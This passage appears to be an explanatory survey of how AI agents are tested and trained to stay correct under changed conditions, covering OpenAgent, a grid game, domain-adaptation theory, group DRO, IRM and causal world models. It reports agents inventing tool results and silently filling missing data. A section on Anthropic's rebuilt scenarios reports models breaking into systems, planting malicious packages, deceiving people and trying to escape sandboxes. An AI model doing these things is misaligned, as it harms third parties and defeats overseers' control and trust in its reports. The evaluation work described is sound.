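Testers start by listing the assumptions that the agent could have picked up in training. For example, an office agent might back up old folders and then delete the originals. In its training, every request named a folder, deleted files went to a recycle bin, and a reply without an error message meant that the action had worked. The agent could have learned to rely on these patterns because they always held, even though nobody set out to teach them.

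Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check such a list for gaps. Their framework, OpenAgent, sorts the changes a tool-using agent can face into four dimensions: the requests it receives, the tools it can use, the observations it gets back, and the whole domain, where all three change together but the underlying problem keeps its structure. The table applies these dimensions to the office agent.

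| Dimension | What the agent takes for granted | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The user says which folder to archive | The request leaves the folder out |
| Tools | Deleted files go to a recycle bin | The tool keeps its name, but its documentation now describes permanent deletion |
| Observations | No error message means success | The backup tool fails and returns an empty reply |
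| Whole domain | The folders hold office documents | The agent does the same work on patient records |

Testers change one assumption at a time and also run the unchanged test for comparison. If they changed three assumptions at once and the agent failed, they wouldn't know which change was responsible.

Some failures only appear when two things change at once. Suppose the office agent deletes a folder unless the backup tool reports a problem. If the backup fails and the tool reports it, the agent stops. If the backup works but the report comes back empty, the agent deletes the folder, which does no harm because a copy exists. The files are lost only when the backup fails and the report is empty, so testing each change alone would not reveal the problem. Ten assumptions give 10 single changes, 45 pairs and 1,024 total combinations, so testers can usually cover the pairs but have to choose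 among the larger combinations. It seems sensible to start with those that could lead to an irreversible action.

The share of tasks completed is not enough as a score, because some changes make a task impossible and the right response is then to refuse. Other changes leave a way around, and the agent should find it. A test needs both kinds of task, since an agent that refused everything would look perfect on the impossible ones. Lv and colleagues therefore score the refusal rate on impossible tasks separately. They also count invalid tool calls and the number of calls the agent needs, and they measure recovery with a formula:

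$$\text{AES}=e^{-(n_{\text{old}}-1)}$$

AES stands for "active exploration score", and n_old is the number of times the agent makes the call that no longer works. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, and one that tries the broken call three times scores about 0.14. The formula cannot produce exactly 0, but some reported scores are 0, presumably for agents that never make the corrected call.

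### The OpenAgent experiments

The agent in these experiments answers questions about places in Beijing by calling 12 tools. One tool turns a phone number into a place name, another turns a name into coordinates, and others calculate distances or ticket prices, so a question can take up to six steps. Lv and colleagues replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings to stop the model from answering from memory. They wrote 6,050 questions for training and 880 for testing, and drew the two sets from separate parts of the database.

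One version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked examples. Another learned by reinforcement learning, attempting the tasks itself and receiving a reward based 80% on a correct answer and 20% on the right format. Under unchanged conditions, the supervised agent answered about 82% of the test questions correctly and the reinforcement-trained agent about 91%, compared with 29% for the original model.

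The next table gives the accuracy of both agents after some of the changes. Where the experimenters altered three tools one at a time, the figure is the average over the three.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Observations arrive in a new format | 82% | 90% |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 75% | 61% |
| A familiar tool name now has a different function | 50% | 69% |
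| A tool reports an error, but another tool would work | 55% | 68% |
| A tool reports that another has replaced it | 57% | 89% |
| The tools depend on each other in the opposite order | 40% | 44% |
| The same kinds of task concern medical facilities | 59% | 88% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning did better in most rows, but irrelevant text hurt it much more. A developer who had tested only changes to the tools would have missed this weakness.

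The accuracy figures also make the supervised agent look better than it was. About 28% of the questions concern distances, so an agent could get all of them wrong and still answer more than half of the test correctly. The recovery scores are more revealing. In one experiment, the distance tool returned a message that a parameter now had to be set to 3 instead of 2. The supervised agent scored 0 for recovery and the reinforcement-trained agent scored 1. But the reinforcement-trained agent's overall accuracy still fell to about 69%, so making the corrected call promptly did not guarantee a correct answer.

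Supervised training seems to have removed an ability the model already had. When a tool's reply named a replacement, the original model scored between 0.72 and 1 for recovery, depending on the tool, but only between 0.12 and 0.32 after supervised training. Lv and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on clean examples, in which every observation confirms that the last action worked, learns to carry on without using them.

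### A false belief in one agent, a bad decision in the other

The two agents failed differently on impossible tasks. In one task, the only tool for calculating distances returned a message saying it was unavailable. The supervised agent claimed to have used the tool and gave a made-up distance of 10,343.2 metres. In a similar run, the reinforcement-trained agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, proposed to assume a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise", and gave that as its answer. The reinforcement-trained agent sometimes correctly refused impossible tasks, while the supervised agent almost never did.

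The supervised agent mistook a failed call for a successful one, which is an error of belief. The reinforcement-trained agent had the facts right, so correcting its beliefs would not have helped. Its reward was designed as if every problem had a solution, and it had never been rewarded for refusing. In a test that recorded only final answers, the two failures would have looked the same, although they need different remedies. Lv and colleagues also propose adding disturbed examples to supervised training as a remedy.

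Errors were harder to notice when a request left out information. One request was for the distance between two points but omitted the second point's latitude. The reinforcement-trained agent used the first point's latitude instead and reported 8,312 metres without warning the user. Testers would catch this error only by reading the tool calls.

An agent can also state one rule and apply another. In one experiment, researchers changed the discount factor in a ticket tool to 0.1. The supervised agent wrote that the original price was 18.8 / 0.1 = 188, but gave 94 as its main answer and 188 only in parentheses. Dividing 18.8 by 0.2, a factor from its training, gives 94.

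These results come from one small model and a narrow set of tasks, so the percentages can't be used to predict how a current commercial agent would perform. However, the pattern does not seem to be an artefact of the simulated tools. Lv and colleagues saw the same weaknesses after they replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents.

### Five language models in a changing grid

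Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested larger models with many disturbances at once. Each agent plays a game on a square grid, where it has to collect three keys and leave through a door within a fixed number of steps, for example 200. It sees only the five-by-five area around it. Some tiles follow a hidden rule. If the agent has plenty of energy when it interacts with one, the tile becomes a key half of the time. If the agent's energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. The agent can use energy to see farther or to reveal hidden tiles.

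The conditions change during play. Some of what the agent sees is wrong, its moves sometimes fail, and hazards spread. Every 25 steps the environment can change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use, and every 50 steps it can move the agent to another tile. After 100 steps the agent's own abilities change, for example so that its moves fail more often. Each model played 50 games on each grid size with all of these disruptions enabled.

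| Model | Won, 6×6 | Won, 8×8 | Won, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The models also played differently. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early moves looking around and needed the fewest steps in the games it won. Qwen3 used most of its energy early by interacting with tiles it did not understand.

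Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the ranking of the models changes with the size of the grid, and they suggest that success depends on whether a model's strategy suits the kind of uncertainty it meets. That may be right, but 50 games are too few to show it. The standard error of a success rate p over n games is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 7 percentage points for a model that wins half of 50 games. On the smallest grid, the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 is a single game. Two of the models also did better on the largest grid than on the middle one, so the claim that performance falls as the grid grows holds only loosely.

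A bigger problem is that the experiments that varied one disturbance at a time used only five games per setting. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it every 10 steps, and the paper suggests the moves helped it explore. But a model that wins 60% of its games would win five in a row about 8% of the time, and with four models and many settings, a few such streaks are likely. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 40% and 50%, testers need nearly 400 runs in each condition.

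The main results include no games with the disturbances switched off, so they show that the models often failed but not how much of the failure the disturbances caused. All five models are also now at least a generation old.

The prompt included a warning that the models' observations might be misleading and that the world could change, so the game tests how well a model handles uncertainty it has been told about. An agent with a mistaken belief usually has no such warning. Testers could run the same games with and without the warning to see how much difference it makes.

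### From the test to other conditions

A successful test is evidence about the conditions tested, and applying the result to different conditions takes further argument. Even under the tested conditions, an agent that never fails in n independent runs could still have a true failure rate of around 3/n, because a rate that high would produce no failures about 5% of the time. For 150 runs, that rate is 2%.

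The classic argument, for programs that sort things into two categories, comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the original conditions the source, S, and the new ones the target, T. For any classifier h from the set H that the learning method can choose from,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

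The error in the target is at most the error in the source, plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions, plus λ, the combined error of the best shared predictor. If these three terms are 5%, 10% and 3%, the classifier is wrong in at most 18% of target cases.

Half the distance, ½d, is the largest gap between how often two classifiers in H disagree in the source and how often the same two disagree in the target. Measuring it requires no correct answers, because the classifiers are compared only with each other. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximate the distance by training a program to tell source examples from target examples. If the program can hardly separate them, the distributions are close in the respects that matter to such classifiers.

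The best shared predictor, h*, is the classifier in H with the lowest total error across both settings:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\right]$$

The proof takes three steps. If h makes a mistake in the target, then either h* makes a mistake there too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most ½d higher than in the source. And in the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Writing ε(h,h*) for the rate of disagreement,

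$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d$$

The two errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

Testers cannot check λ without correct answers from the target, because it includes an error rate there. λ can be large even when the distance is zero, as when "cat" comes to mean dog but the pictures stay the same. A classifier that is right about a picture in the source is then wrong about it in the target, and vice versa, so the two error rates of any classifier add up to 1. λ is therefore 1, and the bound allows the classifier to be wrong every time. If testers had enough correct answers to estimate λ, they could measure the agent's error in the target directly and would not need the bound.

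The numbers are also discouraging for large models. With a limited sample, the distance is itself an estimate, and the bound needs a further term to allow for that:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

Here, d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is, m′ is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For a VC dimension of 1,000, a million examples from each setting and δ = 5%, the term is about 0.68, which leaves almost no guarantee. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that. A sample of target situations that somebody else collected may also not resemble the situations an agent gets itself into.

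The bound is still useful for checking an argument for releasing an agent. Developers can report the agent's test error and some measure of how different deployment looks from the test. They should also say why they expect the same beliefs to be correct in both.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do in new conditions, even if the agent has learned everything about its training environment. They assume that the agent always picks the action with the best expected result according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every action in training. The observer sees the actions and their results but not the model, so the observer can rule out an action in new conditions only if it is worse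 than some alternative according to every model that fits the data.

Their example is a medical assistant that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. B helps all of these patients and A helps half of them, or 40% and 20% of all patients. A hospital now wants to use the assistant for people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to A or B in that condition, and they may differ from the first group in fitness or habits. The assistant might believe that A would help all of them and B none, or the reverse. Its expected advantage of B over A, Δ, could therefore be as low as

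$$\Delta_{\min}=(0.4-0.2)-0.6=-0.4$$

and as high as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Both treatments remain possible choices, even though the observer has complete data from training.

In this example, the observer can rule out A only if B's known advantage is larger than the share of cases that training did not cover. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure in training and B had helped 20% more of all patients than A, B's lowest possible advantage would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the observer could be sure that the assistant would not choose A. Testers therefore gain most by covering the conditions the agent will meet in deployment. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the agent in several environments narrows the range further.

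If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, however much training data there is. This could easily happen, for instance if a developer told an agent that patients at a new hospital were different but gave no details. Information about the new patients can help the observer predict the agent's actions, but it is not always enough.

The result assumes a very competent agent, and relaxing the assumptions usually makes prediction harder. In the example, if the assistant's beliefs about training can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, B's lowest possible advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The range of possible advantages also widens if the agent's goal is only correlated with the intended one.

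However, these are worst cases over every model that fits the data, including very strange ones. A real agent may extrapolate sensibly, and knowledge of its internal workings or of the causal structure of the task can rule out many of the strange models. But a developer who relies on sensible extrapolation is assuming something that the agent's behaviour in the test didn't prove.

### Anthropic's rebuilt scenarios

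Anthropic had no warning of the 2026 incidents from its pre-release audits, because those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since rebuilt the incidents as a capture-the-flag exercise on a realistic simulated internet, where the only solution lies outside the stated limits. An automated auditor sets up the situation and tries to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

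Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement since Mythos 5 is large, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had even lower rates, 21% and 22%, so there is no steady trend and Mythos 5 looks like an exception. Anthropic cautions that the exact rates and the order of the models depend on how the auditor works. It also doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in real use.

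In a second test, models faced coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The tasks covered software, data and operations work, so the problem extends beyond cybersecurity exercises.

In the rebuilt exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had said that the environment was simulated. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that everything was fake, and were less likely to do harm when they did conclude this.

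The original error was to mistake the real internet for a simulation. A simulated internet cannot fully reproduce that error, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. A harmful run in the test has two possible explanations. The model may have noticed real flaws in the simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that read like the language model output they were. In that case, it might behave well on the real internet, where those flaws would be missing. Or it may have wanted to finish the task and settled on a convenient belief, which it could also do on the real internet.

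How well a test predicts real behaviour depends on whether the evidence looks the same to the model, since the model can act only on what it observes. If no model could tell a simulation from the real thing, harmful behaviour in the simulation would carry over to real use, even though the model's belief was true in the simulation. Testers could check how close a simulation is to this standard by mixing its output with genuine output and having separate copies of the model judge which is which, much as Anthropic did with the incident transcripts.

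Those transcripts also offer a way around the problem, because the evidence in them really came from the internet. When Anthropic gave them to the newer models, it also asked the models, just before the harmful step, whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time in the Mythos 5 transcript and 79% in the research model's, though it was again continuing another model's work. Even the best of the tested models therefore failed to recognize real evidence in a fifth to a third of cases, so at least some of the harm in the simulated exercise could probably also happen on real systems.

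## Training the agent to stay correct under changed conditions

An agent trained only on systems with a recycle bin will learn that it can restore deleted files. Developers can correct this belief by also training the agent on systems where deletion is permanent. They can instead keep the same training data and change the objective so that the agent relies less on patterns that hold in only some training environments. Both methods aim to keep the agent's beliefs correct when conditions change, whether or not the agent notices the change.

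### Domain randomization

Roboticists often train robots in a simulator that differs from the real world, and they usually don't know exactly how. In domain randomization, the simulator randomly sets friction, lighting, and the colours and weights of objects for each training episode. A robot that succeeds across the whole range can't depend on any single value, so it has a good chance of succeeding with the real values if they fall within the range.

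Developers could use the same method against the misleading "staging" banner in the invented server example. In training, 90% of the simulated environments and 1% of the real ones showed it. Suppose the developers pick a share r of all the training environments and toss a coin to decide whether each of these shows the banner. The banner is now more likely in a simulation by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9(1-r)+0.5r}{0.01(1-r)+0.5r}$$

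This factor falls from 90 to about 15 when r is 10%, to 2.7 when r is 50%, and to 1 when r is 100%. A little randomization is not enough, because with r at 10%, an agent that starts from even odds and sees the banner will still be 94% sure that it is in a simulation, although the right figure in deployment is 50%. Randomizing the banner also doesn't correct wrong starting odds, which would require a different mix of environments.

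Developers have to know which features to randomize. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe the equivalent for images, such as random crops and colour changes, as "feature removal". They write that it helps in new conditions if the practitioner is lucky enough to choose changes that cancel the misleading correlations. Removing the wrong feature can do harm. For example, if developers randomized the certificate details that distinguish the real internet from a simulated one, the agent would learn to ignore some of its best evidence about which one it is on.

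### Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning

Lv and colleagues applied this idea to language-model agents, to repair the weaknesses they had found in their supervised agent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\right]$$

Here h is the history of a run so far, a is the next action in the example, and π is the probability the model gives that action. Every history in the training data comes from a successful run, so the model gets no examples of what to do after a failed call.

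Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning leaves the training method alone and replaces a share α of the clean examples with altered ones:

$$D=(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{clean}}\;\cup\;\alpha\, G(D_{\text{clean}})$$

G stands for the program that makes the alterations, of which there are three kinds.

| Alteration | Clean example | Altered example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed feedback | Call, result | Call, notice that something has changed, corrected call, result |
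| Fatal error | Call, result, next call | Call, error with no alternative tool, refusal |
| Renamed tools | Familiar tool names and documentation | Synonyms, reworded documentation and meaningless additions |

The model then learns to produce the corrected call or the refusal the same way it learns any other action. When tools are renamed, it has to use the documentation to choose the right one, because the names no longer match the ones it memorized.

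Lv and colleagues set α to 30% and retrained the same small model on the same map tasks. They tested it on the hardest task from each level of their test suite: a familiar tool name with a new function, a replaced tool, tools whose order of dependence is reversed, and a failed tool with no alternative. After 800 training steps, the table gives the change in accuracy from unchanged conditions for the first three tasks and the rate of correct refusals for the fourth.

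| Training examples | New function | Tool replaced | Opposite order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| All three alterations | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| Changed feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |

The accuracy losses are probably percentages of the original accuracy, not percentage points. The first loss, after 200 steps of ordinary training, was 67.7, but the agent's accuracy under unchanged conditions was only about 66% at that stage, so it could not have fallen by 67.7 points. The losses also differ from those in the earlier experiments, where the opposite order cut the supervised agent's accuracy by about half. The contrast between the rows is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

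Each alteration mainly repairs the failure that resembles it. Practice with changed feedback taught the agent to switch tools after an error, but it still refused only 1.7% of the impossible tasks, where there was no other tool to find. Practice with fatal errors taught it to refuse and did little else. Renaming the tools also helped with the opposite order, and Lv and colleagues suggest that it made the model read the documentation, which states the new order. Only the case where a familiar name had a new function clearly needed several alterations together.

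The high refusal rate doesn't come from refusing everything. The first three tasks have solutions, so refusing them counts as a wrong answer, and the losses on those tasks are small.

The choice of α made less difference. At 20%, the refusal rate was 90.4% and the three losses were 6.9, 7.7 and 15.8. At 40%, the refusal rate was 96.4% and the losses were 5.3, 7.8 and 11.1. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many altered examples weaken what the agent learns from the clean ones. That is plausible, but the results for 30% and 40% are so close that another training run might reverse their order.

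It is less clear how far the training carries over to changes that nobody anticipated. Lv and colleagues generated the training alterations without using the specific variations in the test, but both include replaced tools and fatal errors. Only the opposite order test has no direct counterpart in training. The largest loss remained on that test, although it still fell by about two thirds. Wang and colleagues argue that a method limited to a fixed set of changes cannot cover a deployment where nobody can list the possible changes. They are right that such a method cannot guarantee coverage, but the opposite order result suggests that training can also help with changes the agent has not practised.

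The refusal test covers only failed tools. A request that leaves out a latitude is impossible to fulfill too, and the agent might still make up the missing number. Lv and colleagues also tested the remedy only on the same small model and simulated tools, not with the live driving-distance service.

The method also applies only to supervised training. An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward for refusing, as in Anthropic's tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure.

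### Training for the worst group

If the training data already contain some exceptions to a misleading pattern, developers can give those exceptions more influence instead of using altered examples. To test this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would be 98.8% accurate.

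Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples, so 56 images hardly count. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the group with the worst results:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ for the loss on one example, and P_g for the distribution of examples in group g. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background.

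This objective protects against changes in the proportions of the groups. The average loss over any mixture of groups is at most the worst group's loss, so a network with a 10% error rate in its worst group will have an error rate of at most 10% on any mixture. In the server example, only one in 10,000 training environments was a real server with a "staging" banner. Ordinary training would give these servers almost no weight, but group DRO would give them as much weight as needed to reduce their loss.

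In practice, group DRO did little to improve large networks at first. The table shows accuracy on new images or sentences from the worst group. In CelebA, a collection of portraits in which few men have blond hair, the network has to recognize hair colour. In MultiNLI, the network has to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and words like "never" are misleading evidence that they do.

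| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO, standard settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example perfectly. The training loss was close to zero in every group, including the worst, so the new objective gave almost the same result as the old one. A network can memorize 56 images of waterbirds on land, but that doesn't help it classify new ones.

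Sagawa and colleagues solved this by preventing a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large parameters. Average accuracy fell slightly, for example from 97.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds. Stopping early was not enough by itself, since with the ordinary objective it reduced accuracy for the worst Waterbirds group to 6.7%.

Even with a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. This directs more of the training towards small groups.

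Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so developers must already know which cue is misleading. It also can't help with a group that has no examples. If deletion was never permanent in training, reweighting the data won't teach an office agent that deletion can be permanent.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, only requires developers to record which environment each example came from. They don't need to know the misleading cue. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. IRM looks for links that stay the same across environments, such as the link between cows and their shape, rather than links that vary, such as the one between cows and grass.

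It splits the network into two parts. The first, Φ, turns an image into a set of features, and the second, w, turns the features into an answer. Training minimizes the total loss under the condition that the same w is the best possible choice in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

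R^e is the average loss in environment e. If Φ keeps the colour of the background, the best w in the second country gives more weight to grass than the best w in the first. Then no single w is best in both countries, so the condition rules out this Φ.

The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\right]$$

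Here Φ is the whole network and w is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient measures whether the loss in an environment would fall if the network were slightly more or less confident in all its answers. It is zero in every environment only if the network's confidence is right everywhere, at least on this simple measure. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its training method, IRM, on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that relies only on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with IRM was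 right 70.8% of the time in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, reached 73.0% in the test.

Giving more weight to the worse of the two training environments would not have worked, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. Group DRO could have worked with groups based on colour and label, but only for developers who already knew that colour was misleading.

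IRM has a similar limitation, since it can discard a cue only if the cue's reliability varies across the training environments. If colour had matched the label in 90% of cases in both environments, it would have looked as dependable as shape, and more useful. Splitting one dataset into random halves doesn't help, because the halves have the same distribution. If an agent had found a recycle bin in every training environment, IRM would keep the rule that deleted files can be recovered, because the rule held in all of them.

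The mathematical guarantee covers only linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the model. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove an equivalent for neural networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments. They also suggest treating reinforcement learning episodes as separate environments, which would be a natural way to apply the method to agents.

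### How ordinary training compares

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written *Invariant Risk Minimization*, soon published a less encouraging comparison of IRM, group DRO and six other methods with ordinary training. They used seven collections of images, each with several environments, held out one environment at a time for testing, and trained 45,900 networks in total. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for group DRO and 67.2% for the best of the eight methods. Earlier papers had reported larger gains partly because they compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz strengthened theirs with a larger network, random changes to the images and careful tuning.

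This result is compatible with the large gains that Sagawa and colleagues found for group DRO, because the two tests measured different things. In Waterbirds, the training data contained every group, and the test scored the model on the group where it did worst. The later comparison used an entirely new test environment and reported an average score. Group DRO protects well against new proportions of familiar situations, but there is little evidence that it helps with unfamiliar ones.

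The coloured-digit results also show that methods like IRM depend on how their settings, such as λ, are chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them by accuracy on held-back data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three environments. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A network that ignores colour scores worse wherever colour is reliable, so a developer with only training data would reject the settings that work best in deployment. A developer with labelled deployment data could choose better settings, but could also just train on that data.

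These results are from 2020, but the gains since then have been small. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares methods on PACS, a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Ordinary training is right 85.5% of the time, and Arith, a 2025 method, 86.5%. On another collection, VLCS, the figures are 77.5% and 79.4%. Most of these numbers come from separate papers, so differences in tuning could explain gaps of this size. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, beat all recent methods on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark. Because ordinary training performs so well, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) repeats the comparison for systems that combine several kinds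 of input.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* also identifies a case where ordinary training on pooled data is provably not the best choice. In posterior drift, as in concept shift, the same observation has different right answers in different environments, so a model that also receives information about its environment can do better. This seems especially relevant to agents. If deletion is reversible on some systems and permanent on others, an agent trained on pooled data might learn only that deletion is usually reversible, and a search for rules that hold on every system would find none about deletion. An agent that takes the type of system into account can learn both rules, but in a new environment it would still need something like the system's documentation to know which rule applies.

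All of these comparisons used classifiers, mostly of images, so they are weak evidence about agents. They still suggest that developers should first collect more varied data and tune ordinary training well. Group DRO is worth trying if developers know of a rare group that matters.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a large range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly. The agent can use it to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them, which it couldn't do from correlations alone.

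An invented example shows why the agent's choices reveal its causal knowledge. An agent has to predict whether last night's backup failed. In its training data, backups failed 20% of the time when the disk was full and 5% of the time overall. Full disks may cause failures, or old computers may tend to have both full disks and failing backups, in which case filling a disk would not affect the backup.

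Now experimenters tell the agent how they will interfere with a randomly chosen computer. With probability q they break the backup program, and otherwise they fill the disk. If filling the disk makes the backup fail with probability p, the total chance of failure is q + (1−q)p. The best prediction changes from "worked" to "failed" when this chance reaches one half, which happens at

$$q^*=\frac{\tfrac12-p}{1-p}$$

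The best prediction changes at q = 0.375 if full disks cause the failures (p = 20%), and at about q = 0.47 if they don't (p = 5%). An agent that makes the best prediction for every q must change its answer at the right point, so an observer who sees where it changes can calculate p. The proof uses the same kind of search to recover the causal model of everything that affects the agent's score, including variables the agent never observes directly.

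The exact theorem assumes an agent that picks the best policy under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. For almost all environments, these policies determine the full causal model. Real agents are not perfect, so a second theorem covers policies that fall short of the best by up to δ. The recovered model is then approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may leave out weak causes. A third theorem is the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to act well under such shifts.

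Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor can't retrain there by making random decisions and watching the results. To judge the patients' risks correctly, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that judged risks as well as the doctor in every such ward would need the same knowledge, though it might not store that knowledge in a recognizable form.

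This theorem is compatible with the result of Bellot and colleagues, who showed that an agent's behaviour in training is not always enough to predict its behaviour elsewhere, because it assumes an observer who sees the agent's choices under every intervention and not only in the training environment.

### Why the theorem is not a training method

The theorem establishes what an agent must know if it is already robust, but doesn't explain how to train one. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it still can't learn one if the training data don't determine it. In the backup example, both explanations fit the data equally well, so more nights of the same records, however many, would not show which is correct.

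Filling the disks of randomly chosen computers would separate them. Domain randomization makes this kind of random change in a simulator, which is another reason to think it can correct an agent's beliefs. But a simulated backup fails on a full disk only if the developers programmed it to, so the agent will learn any mistake they made about real backups.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment and, in the main version, that it knows what has changed. An agent robust to fewer shifts may need less causal knowledge. The proof further assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a system that makes predictions but not of one that edits files and then reads the results. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to agents that affect their environment, and *General agents contain world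 models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals.

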